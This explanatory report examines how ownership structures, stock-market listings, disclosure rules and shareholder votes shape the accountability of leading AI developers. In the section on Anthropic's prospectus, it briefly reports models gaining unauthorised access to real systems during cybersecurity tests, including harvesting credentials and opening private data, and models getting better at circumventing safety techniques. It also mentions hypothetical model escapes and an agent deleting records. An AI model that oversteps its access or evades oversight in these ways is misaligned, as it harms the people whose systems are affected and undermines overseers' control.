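# Ownership structure and the accountability of companies building advanced AI

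## Who owns and controls the companies building advanced AI?

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. Their directors and executives decide which models to train, what tests a model must pass and when to release it to the public. Laws now limit some of these choices but leave most to the company, and who can replace the decision-makers varies widely between companies. A charity appoints the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook. Trustees with no financial stake choose most of the board at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Microsoft's large and dispersed group of shareholders elects its board. These arrangements affect how much outsiders can change a company's decisions about safety and release.

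### Shares, votes and directors

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it normally carries two kinds of rights. Economic rights entitle the holder to part of the company's profits and value. Control rights let the holder vote on board members and on major decisions such as a merger. In the simplest company, someone who owns 5% of the shares has a claim to 5% of the value and casts 5% of the votes. The founders and their lawyers can separate the two kinds of rights when they write the company's charter, and several leading AI developers have done so.

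A company's directors have final legal authority over it. As a board, they hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest commitments, and they leave daily management to executives. A shareholder with most of the votes therefore has no right to give orders to an engineer or cancel a product, but can replace the directors, who can do both.

Large American companies usually hold these elections once a year. Before the meeting, the company sends shareholders a proxy statement listing the candidates and other business, and most shareholders send in their votes instead of attending. When there are as many candidates as seats, as there normally are, Amazon (2026) requires each candidate to receive more votes for than against. Microsoft (2025) likewise required a majority of votes cast when its shareholders elected twelve directors in 2025. Under ordinary rules, shareholders can cast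 all their votes again for each seat, so someone with 51% of the votes can fill the entire board.

At OpenAI, control is not proportional to economic stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the company completed a reorganisation in October 2025, its charitable parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares in the business, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. Although its stake was slightly smaller than Microsoft's, the Foundation alone appoints all the directors, through special voting rights that do not depend on the size of its shareholding. Its power to remove directors is a little weaker because it is not exclusive to the Foundation, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the reorganisation.

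### The main legal forms

A private company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, whoever owns them. It can be very large and have many investors. OpenAI is private, and investors valued it at $852 billion in mid-2026. A listed company is one whose shares trade on an exchange, so it must publish regular reports on its finances and risks. A company usually becomes listed through an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. Before the sale, it must issue a prospectus describing its business, risks and ownership. In the United States, the prospectus is part of a filing called an S-1.

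Two AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February and listed in June. Anthropic listed on 19 November. SpaceX raised $75 billion and Anthropic a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI announced in June that it had filed a confidential S-1, a draft that the regulator reviews before the public can read it, but it set no date for a share sale. It said in a statement that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026).

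A company can sell shares to the public without giving the public control. Many companies issue dual-class shares, which means two or more classes with different voting power, and the founders usually keep the class with more votes. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg (2026) cites these figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

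Alphabet, the parent of Google, has three classes of shares: Class B shares carry ten votes each, Class A shares carry one and Class C shares carry none. In April 2026, Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin had 25.3%, according to Alphabet (2026), which gave the two founders a majority between them but not individually. Zuckerberg had a majority on his own at the same date, with 60.8% of the votes and far less than half of the shares, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026).

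American exchanges classify a listed company as a controlled company when one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. They excuse controlled companies from some rules, including the rule that most directors be independent of management. SpaceX is the clearest example among the AI developers. According to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders also elect a majority of the board in a separate vote. Musk owns most of the Class B shares. He held about 82.3% of all votes after the banks that ran the sale bought all the extra shares their option allowed, which SpaceX (2026) confirmed when the offering closed.

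The forms described so far determine who votes, but a public benefit corporation changes what directors must consider. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the form mainly as a freedom for the board to pursue the mission alongside profit, while Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the balancing as a requirement. Both descriptions are right, but neither shows how much weight the mission will get when it would cost a great deal of money. The form also does not change who elects the directors, so a founder with 80% of the votes could still choose the whole board.

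OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, but it has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Under nonprofit control, a charity or foundation can appoint and remove the directors of a business. A charity has no shareholders, so nobody can buy a majority of it. Its board typically chooses its own successors, and in the United States, state attorneys general supervise it. In September 2026 the Foundation still described itself as keeping control of the company. However, the two boards have largely the same members. When the new structure began, every Foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the board of the business. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is also not a member of the company's board, which he observes without a vote.

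Anthropic has a purpose trust instead of a parent company. Trustees ordinarily manage property for the benefit of particular people, but those of a purpose trust must use it to further an aim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls for five trustees who are shielded from any financial interest in the company. A separate share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the trust chooses four directors and the founders choose three.

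### The position in December 2026

The table applies these definitions to ten developers. Besides the companies already described, it includes Mistral, a French developer; DeepSeek, a Chinese developer founded by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng; and Zhipu, a Chinese developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The American entries are based on filings and the companies' own statements. The entries for Mistral and DeepSeek are less certain, because neither company has to issue a prospectus or proxy statement and the agreements among their owners are private.

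| Company | Listed? | Who can elect most of the board | Votes of outside investors | Legal duty to a mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director | No say in appointing directors | Yes, as a public benefit corporation |
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust | One vote per Class A share, at most 49.9% of the general vote; no vote on the trust's directors | Yes, as a public benefit corporation |
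| Google (parent: Alphabet) | Yes | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | One vote per Class A share, none per Class C share | None |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg | One vote per Class A share, against ten for each Class B share | None |
| Microsoft | Yes | Shareholders generally; nobody has a majority | One vote per share | None |
| Amazon | Yes | Shareholders generally; nobody has a majority | One vote per share | None |
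| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Yes, since June 2026 | Elon Musk | One vote per Class A share, against ten for each Class B share | None |
| Mistral | No | Founders and private investors, on private terms | Private terms | None known |
| DeepSeek | No | Liang Wenfeng, on reported holdings | Private terms | None known |
| Zhipu | Yes, in Hong Kong | Shareholders in general meeting | One vote per share | None known |

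Seven of the ten companies are publicly listed, but among the American ones only Microsoft and Amazon let investors at large choose the board. Investors who were not Microsoft insiders held $3.6 trillion of its stock at the end of 2025, according to the company's *Form 10-K* (2026). Most of them hold small fractions of the company, so many institutions would have to vote together to outvote management.

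Some of the companies in the table own parts of others. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic, and Lichtenberg lists them among the holders of its Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the shares the public can buy but ordinarily no votes. Like Microsoft at OpenAI, they have invested without getting a vote on who directs the company. They may still have influence, since an investor that also supplies computing power could withhold it.

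### What accountability requires

A company is accountable to outsiders when they can learn what it does, demand reasons for it, and penalize the company if the reasons are poor. All three are necessary, because people cannot object to a decision they don't know about, and a company can safely ignore objections if it faces no penalty for doing so.

A stock market listing mainly helps outsiders learn about a company. Securities law compels Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX to publish their voting figures, but private companies face fewer such requirements. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well OpenAI is governed when companies like it are "not required to make very much public". Even for listed companies, the reporting rules exist to protect investors, so a reader of the filings may learn a lot about revenue but little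 about why executives thought a particular model safe enough to release.

A shareholder who wants the board to give reasons for its decisions can put a resolution, called a shareholder proposal, to a vote at the annual meeting. The proposal does not usually bind the board, but the board normally publishes a response. Meta's May 2026 meeting had ten such proposals. In one, the National Legal and Policy Center asked for a yearly report on the risks of improperly using outside data to develop AI. Meta's board replied that its existing reviews and disclosures made the report unnecessary, and it recommended a vote against all ten proposals. Investors could not make the board give better reasons, because Zuckerberg's votes can defeat any proposal that needs a majority.

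Imposing consequences is the hardest of the three, and it does not always require a vote. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff revolted and investors pressed for his return. Within four days Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving the board. Neither the staff nor the investors could elect directors, but the company needed the staff's labour and the investors' money, and that was enough to undo a decision by a board with full legal control.

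So a company can have one of the three parts without the others. Anyone can read how SpaceX distributes its votes, but ordinary investors can't use that knowledge to remove a director. The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's board at any time, a severe sanction, but the public sees little of the evidence on which the Foundation would act. Legal form alone is therefore not enough to rank the ten companies by accountability.

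### Voice, exit and the direction of pressure

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how people respond when an organisation disappoints them. It distinguishes exit, which means leaving, as a customer does by changing brands, from voice, which means staying and trying to change things. Complaints carry more weight when they come from people who could leave, but where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its most determined critics. Hirschman's early example was the Nigerian railway, which kept running badly after lorries began to compete with it because the customers most likely to protest had moved their goods to the road.

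Investors can influence a company through voice, which means votes, proposals and argument, or through exit, which means selling shares or refusing to buy them. Selling existing shares does not change the company's bank balance, because another investor pays for them. It affects the company only if many holders sell and the price falls, which makes raising new money more expensive and reduces the value of staff pay that comes in shares. Refusing to buy new shares withholds money from the company directly. This matters for AI developers, which need very large sums for computing, and it gives investors in a private company some leverage even where they have no exchange on which to sell.

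Days before SpaceX's offering, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to the voting structure in a letter. CII (2026) pointed out that Class B holders would elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share existed, whatever happened to the rest of the votes. The objection was not backed by much refusal to buy, and investors bought $75 billion of the stock. Some may have agreed with the letter and still thought the shares a good purchase.

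A company's exposure to outside pressure depends on votes, funding, disclosure and its need for staff and customers. The direction of that pressure depends on what the people applying it want. Boardroom Alpha (2026) lists proposals at Alphabet's June 2026 annual meeting for stronger board oversight of AI and an assessment of AI-generated misinformation. The same ballot included requests for reports on "politicized content moderation" and on risks to viewpoint diversity, which investors usually raise when they think a company restricts too much.

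Suppose Alphabet had a model that was ready except for one more month of misuse testing. Investors worried about misinformation could use their votes and letters to ask for the extra month. Investors who thought the filters were already too strict, or who were concerned about lost revenue, could ask for immediate release. Page and Brin have a majority of the votes when they vote together, so Alphabet could ignore either demand.

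## Does a stock-market listing make a company easier to hold to account?

A stock-market listing lets outside shareholders read a company's accounts and sue if those accounts mislead them, even when, as at Alphabet, they cannot outvote Page and Brin. Journalists, regulators and others who own no shares can also read the published information. But a listing also puts pressure on the company, because investors compare its results with their expectations every few months. Research on mines, industrial polluters and nursing homes suggests that publishing safety records can improve conduct, while owners who want quick profits can make it worse.

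### What a listed company must disclose, and when

Disclosure starts with the prospectus, which contains audited accounts, the main shareholders, executives' pay, important lawsuits and a section of "risk factors". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reviews drafts but does not vouch for their accuracy. A company may submit its drafts confidentially if it publishes the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft on 1 June. It published the prospectus on 26 October, after the SEC had been reviewing it for almost five months. The public then had just over three weeks to read it before trading began.

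After listing, a company must file an annual report with audited accounts and updated risk factors within 60 to 90 days of the end of its financial year, depending on its size and how long it has been listed. It must also file three quarterly reports a year, according to a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026). Larger companies have 40 days after the quarter ends to file these and others have 45, according to a briefing by another law firm, Fenwick, *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*.

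A listed company must report any event on an SEC list within four business days, rather than wait for its next quarterly report. The list includes major new contracts, the departure of a director and bankruptcy, and in 2023 the SEC added cyberattacks that the company judges important to investors. The list has no entry for a failed safety test or for a model that gets out of its test environment. Investors hear of such events promptly only if they fall under another entry or the company chooses to disclose them.

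Much of what a listed company must disclose depends on whether a fact is "material", which in American law means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A flaw that could drive away a company's largest customer is clearly material, but one that would mostly harm strangers, with little chance of a lawsuit or a lost sale, may not be.

The SEC's proposed rule, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), would let companies file one midyear report instead of quarterly ones. Supporters of less frequent reporting have long argued that it would free managers from chasing quarterly targets, but it would also make outsiders wait longer for news. The rule was still a proposal in late November, when a group of professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated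 the harms.

### How investors can sue

Investors can sue over a misleading statement in two main ways. One is under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement, including the prospectus. People who bought shares in the offering can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares if the document contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact that it should have included. They do not have to show that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

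Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Suppose the prospectus had concealed a serious fault, and the shares stood at $50 when investors sued. Someone who paid $83 could claim up to $33 a share. The limit would be the same for someone who paid $111.50 that morning and could trace the shares to the offering, because the law doesn't count any amount paid above the offering price. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that something else had caused part of the fall.

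The other route is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers statements made at any time. It also applies to private companies' shares, but investors must prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly and that the deception caused their loss. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let courts presume that investors in an active public market had relied on a false statement, since the market price would have reflected it. That made it practical for one investor to sue on behalf of many in a class action. Private companies' shares have no such market, so each investor would usually have to prove reliance separately.

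Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $350 million in 2024 to settle a lawsuit over a privacy flaw it had not disclosed to investors. Google found the flaw in its social network, Google+, in 2018. It had exposed users' private data, and staff warned executives in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, the share price fell, and Rhode Island sued on behalf of its pension fund. A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeal court revived the main claims in 2021. An AI company that described model escapes as only a possibility after one had happened would run a similar risk.

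In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by publishing half of a worrying test result than by publishing nothing, unless some other rule requires disclosure. Securities-fraud laws also compensate only people who traded the shares. If a company's AI agent deleted a hospital's records, the hospital would have to sue under some other law.

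SpaceX is trying to limit shareholders' access to court. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes terms that send shareholder disputes to a Texas business court and to arbitration, a private process without a judge, and that prohibit class actions. The SEC long opposed compulsory arbitration of federal securities claims but has reversed that policy. Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware’s Newest Dilemma* (2026) summarises a paper by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who consider such terms invalid or of uncertain validity when they cover investors' own claims. They expect some states to change their laws to permit them. Supporters say arbitration would cut wasteful litigation, while opponents say it would weaken deterrence. It would probably also keep more evidence from the public. Lawyers told Law360 that SpaceX could face an impractical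 number of separate arbitrations, so the terms might not save it trouble.

### What a private company owes the public

A private American company need not publish accounts, risk factors or news of major events. When it sells shares to wealthy individuals and institutions, it usually files a short notice with the SEC that names its executives and the amount raised. Large investors negotiate for more information in contracts that outsiders do not see. (The transparency laws that California and New York have written for AI developers apply whether or not a company is listed.)

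A private company must start filing reports with the SEC once it has more than $10 million in assets and one class of its shares has either 2,000 recorded holders or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. The count excludes most staff who received shares as pay, and an investment fund normally counts as one holder however many people put money into it. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can therefore stay below the limits on holders.

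A listed investor's accounts sometimes reveal a little about a private company. Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses reduced its own net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter ending September 2025. Dividing that by Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% implies that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion that quarter. The estimate is rough because the stake changed during that period and tax affects the figure, and it doesn't show what OpenAI spent the money on.

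### What Anthropic's prospectus told outsiders

Anthropic shows how much a listing can add to what the public knows about a company. When it filed confidentially in June 2026, Fortune (2026) pointed out that the public still had no real numbers and that companies sometimes withdraw such filings without anyone hearing of it. The October prospectus showed that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026).

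Anthropic had also promised to spend far more than that on computing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's cash before the share sale covered about a sixth of either amount. Customers can cut their use fairly quickly, but some of the agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls, and missing certain payments could put the company in default on other debts.

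These commitments matter for safety because they give Anthropic a financial incentive not to delay a release. If it held back a finished model for three months of extra testing, it would lose revenue and still owe the minimum payments. Outsiders could not have estimated the size of that incentive from the company's safety policies. The prospectus gives them a basis for asking how Anthropic would pay for a long delay.

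Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, as Mills recounts, a model used a password it had discovered to gain an administrator's powers, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted the company's admission that its models now perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and have become better at getting around some safety techniques. The company warned that its ability to measure how well they are aligned might decline as a result.

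Anthropic's executives had talked about catastrophic risk for years before the filing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Putting such statements in the filing gave them more legal weight, because investors can sue much more easily over a false claim in a prospectus than over one in an interview.

The same threat of lawsuits gives a company reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's, and a reader cannot tell from its length which dangers the company thinks likely. Mills called the warnings the most extreme in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Both readings are reasonable, because Mills was comparing the warnings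 with those of other companies going public, and Mowshowitz was comparing them with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, has a more basic complaint. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) writes that the prospectus covers harms to the public only as they might become costs to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti proposes a separate statement of risks to the public, and has an interest in the idea, having created a register of AI harms that would feed into it. But the prospectus's narrow coverage comes from the reporting rules, which exist to protect investors.

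The warnings did not deter investors, and the company's market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A buyer can believe the warnings of a catastrophe and still expect to profit in the years before it, or think that refusing to buy would not make it less likely.

### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI has not yet made its own prospectus public. On 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it published *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), a one-paragraph statement. The company announced the filing because it expected the news to leak. It thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, but did not name them. Filing early gave it the option of listing sooner if that turned out best.

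In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. He said concerns about safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure because it needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported in June that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. SpaceX's shares had risen and then dropped sharply after its listing, and markets were unsettled. OpenAI was therefore considering a delay before Altman publicly justified one on safety grounds. Both motives may be real, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

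The safety argument for waiting is also weaker than it sounds. Public investors would have no power to appoint OpenAI's directors if the Foundation kept its special voting rights, and directors of a public benefit corporation are already allowed to put the mission ahead of profit. Anthropic listed with similar protections. Waiting does let OpenAI avoid a daily share price, quarterly questions about revenue, and class actions by public shareholders. It also lets OpenAI avoid publishing the kind of figures that Anthropic has now published. If OpenAI postpones a profitable release for safety's sake, the public will have less information to judge how much the company gave up.

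### Does disclosure change conduct?

The best evidence that a stock-market listing can make a company easier to hold to account comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine regulator already published the same records on its website, so the law gave the public almost no new information, but it put the records in documents that investors read.

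Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, tested the effect of this change by comparing American mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not, before and after the law. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% at the affected mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. Output per worker also fell, by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners gave up some production to make the mines safer. The researchers also found signs that investors reacted to the safety records once they appeared in financial reports, which would give managers a reason to improve safety.

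Companies choose whether to list, and the kind of company that lists may be safer or more dangerous to begin with. The mining study deals with this by comparing changes rather than levels. If listed owners always had better equipment, that advantage would exist both before and after 2010 and cancel out. The method fails only if something else affected the SEC-reporting owners at about the same time. In April 2010, an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine, which belonged to a listed company, so some listed owners may have become more careful even without the rule. The result is still strong evidence, because nobody built or bought a mine in order to fall under this rule.

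### When owners press for profit

A listing can also push managers to focus on the next quarter's results. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, and roughly 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. Safety testing beyond what the law requires is also discretionary, so managers could cut it for the same reason.

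Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, looked for evidence of this pressure in companies' accounts. They matched private American firms from a large database with listed firms of similar size in the same industry, over roughly the first decade of this century. The private firms invested about 7% of their total assets a year and the listed firms about 4%. Listed firms also increased their investment less when opportunities improved.

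Matching cannot remove every difference between listed and private firms, so the three economists added other tests. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which is where short-term pressure should be strongest. Private firms also responded more to changes in state corporate taxes, which alter the reward for investing without any action by the firm. These tests make short-term pressure a plausible cause, but the finding does not hold in all data. *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used tax returns representative of American companies and found that listed firms invested more, especially in research and development. Firms also shifted investment towards research after going public. That result may be the better guide for AI companies, where research matters more than buildings.

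Pollution is the closest comparison for harm to outsiders. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) uses data on American greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016 to compare listed and private firms. It separates private firms with independent owners from those owned by private equity and similar funds, which buy companies to resell at a profit. Independent private firms polluted less than listed firms and were less likely to incur penalties from the environmental regulator. Fund-owned firms did no better than listed ones. Among listed firms, those with more mutual-fund ownership and larger boards emitted less, so closer oversight may reduce emissions even where a listing does not.

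Shive and Forster controlled for industry, location, year and many firm characteristics. But an owner who dislikes pollution may also dislike outside shareholders, and these controls would not fully account for that. Their study is therefore weaker evidence of causation than the mining study.

Nursing homes show how much the type of private owner can matter. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta, 2024) followed Medicare patients on short stays in American homes, more than 1,600 of which private equity funds had bought. The homes took in healthier patients after the purchase, so simply comparing death rates would have been misleading. Instead, the study compared patients who lived closer to fund-owned homes with patients who lived closer to others, because people tend to choose a nearby home, and whether the nearest one belongs to a fund has little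 to do with how ill they are. It estimated that fund ownership raised deaths during the stay and the following 90 days by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and it compares fund-owned homes with homes under other owners, few of which were listed companies.

### Why the results differ, and what carries over to AI

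The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Christensen and colleagues studied a change in what owners had to publish, with ownership unchanged. Asker and colleagues and Shive and Forster compared listed and private firms, and the listed firms had both more disclosure and more impatient investors. The nursing-home study examined a change of owner. A fund that has borrowed heavily and plans to sell within a few years can gain from cutting staff, particularly when patients cannot easily judge the care or move elsewhere. So disclosure can help even if the ownership that usually comes with it does harm, and staying private protects the public only if the private owners are patient.

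By that standard, the leading private AI developers do not much resemble independent family firms. Anthropic had to satisfy investors to raise $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, months before it listed. OpenAI's outside investors also expect to sell their shares at a profit eventually. The fund-owned firms in Shive and Forster's study may be a closer match, and they polluted about as much as listed firms. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation weaken the comparison, since neither profits from a quick sale.

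The mining result depends on good measurements. Government inspectors count violations at every mine in much the same way, so an investor can compare owners and a manager knows which number to reduce. AI companies mostly choose their own safety tests and decide how to report the results. Requiring them to include those results in annual reports might push managers to choose easier tests. It would also do little about a catastrophe that has never happened, whereas mine injuries are frequent enough to count each year.

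The findings on investment are even harder to apply to AI companies. In most industries, economists treat low investment as a harm caused by short-term pressure. At an AI company, lower spending on computing could slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities, but lower spending on safety research would make those capabilities harder to control. The investment studies do not separate these two kinds of spending. There is little sign so far that public markets have left AI developers short of money.

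Anthropic's behaviour before its listing shows how hard it is for outsiders to detect commercial pressure. In early September 2026, with its prospectus nearly ready, the company said that its new models' safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session on cybersecurity. OpenAI, further from a listing, was warning customers that its safeguards might block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared the two. Anthropic may have relaxed its standards to please customers, or it may have built filters that raise fewer false alarms. Figures for how many harmful requests got through before and after the change would help settle the question, but no securities rule specifically requires Anthropic to publish them.

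## What can investors change by voting or by selling?

An investor who dislikes what a company is doing can ask other shareholders to vote for a change, or can sell the shares. Most votes on AI safety are only advisory, and in 2025 and 2026 American regulators made it easier for companies to avoid them. Selling passes the shares to another owner, usually at almost the same price. Shareholders have more power when they elect new directors, because that vote is binding.

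### How a shareholder proposal reaches a vote

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires a listed company to include qualifying shareholder proposals in its proxy statement. An investor qualifies by holding $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Each investor may submit one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words, and usually must send it at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous proxy statement. Without the rule, someone with $2,000 of Microsoft stock would have to pay to send a proposal to the other shareholders.

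The company can then try to leave the proposal out on any of 13 grounds. One is that the proposal concerns "ordinary business", such as pricing, or tries to micromanage the company. Another is that shareholders recently voted on much the same subject and gave it too little support. According to *Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026), a subject can return after one attempt if it won 5% of the vote, after two if it won 15%, and after three if it won 25%.

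A company that plans to exclude a shareholder proposal must tell the SEC and the investor 80 days before it files its proxy materials, as Patomak's *A New Chapter for Shareholder Proposals* explains. For decades, companies also asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter", which said that the staff would not object to the exclusion, so the staff informally settled disputes over proposals. In January 2024 the staff refused to let Apple exclude a proposal for a report on its use of AI, and the proposal then received more than a third of the votes cast.

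If the proposal goes forward, it appears beside the board's reply and shareholders vote on it. A proposal at Microsoft passes if it gets more votes for than against, and abstentions don't count. The published percentage can therefore overstate support. In 2024 one proposal won 36% of the votes cast, but those votes came from about 24% of all shares entitled to vote.

Even a majority vote for a shareholder proposal rarely binds the board, because the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, leaves management to the directors. Sponsors therefore write their proposals as requests, which lawyers call "precatory". The Congressional Research Service (2026) distinguishes these from proposals to amend a company's bylaws (its internal rules), which can be binding. Directors who ignore a majority may face protest votes at the next election, but they risk little by ignoring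 a proposal with 20% support.

Shareholder proposals also rarely win a majority. About 7% of those put to a vote in 2026 did, down from 14% in 2025, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Nearly all the winning proposals concerned corporate governance, such as voting rules, rather than social or environmental harm.

### What the SEC and Texas changed

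In February 2025 the SEC made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals as micromanagement. That November, its staff stopped judging most exclusion requests. A company could still get a letter saying that the staff would not object if it stated that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. In August 2026 the staff stopped sending those letters too, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). Companies must still give notice, but an investor who thinks an exclusion is unlawful now has to go to court to challenge it.

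Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, called the November change "an act of hostility toward shareholders", according to Mondaq's *SEC Streamlines the Process for Excluding Shareholder Proposals*. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins later replied that the predicted chaos had not arrived. He said companies had excluded proposals at about the usual rate and investors had filed only six lawsuits, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

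The figures partly support Atkins. Companies sent over 100 fewer exclusion notices in the 2025–26 season, according to Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*. But investors also filed about a fifth fewer proposals, perhaps because some expected companies to exclude them. Exclusion affected new and revised proposals most, which matters for AI because its risks keep changing. Six lawsuits is also a large number by past standards. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. New York City's employee pension fund sued AT&T and reached a settlement, but a lawsuit makes little financial sense for someone with $2,000 of shares.

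On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's own rules would then determine when a company must print a shareholder's proposal. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and forces it to interpret state law. Under a second proposed change, if an investor presented a proposal at the meeting after the company had left it out of its materials, managers could vote against it using the votes of shareholders who had returned the company's voting form, unless those shareholders had opted out.

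The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) objects that the estimate includes no dollar value for the rule's benefits. McRitchie files shareholder proposals and so has an interest in keeping the rule, but the objection is sound, because an estimate of costs alone cannot show that investors would be better off without the rule. The comment period ended on 20 November, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 annual meeting season.

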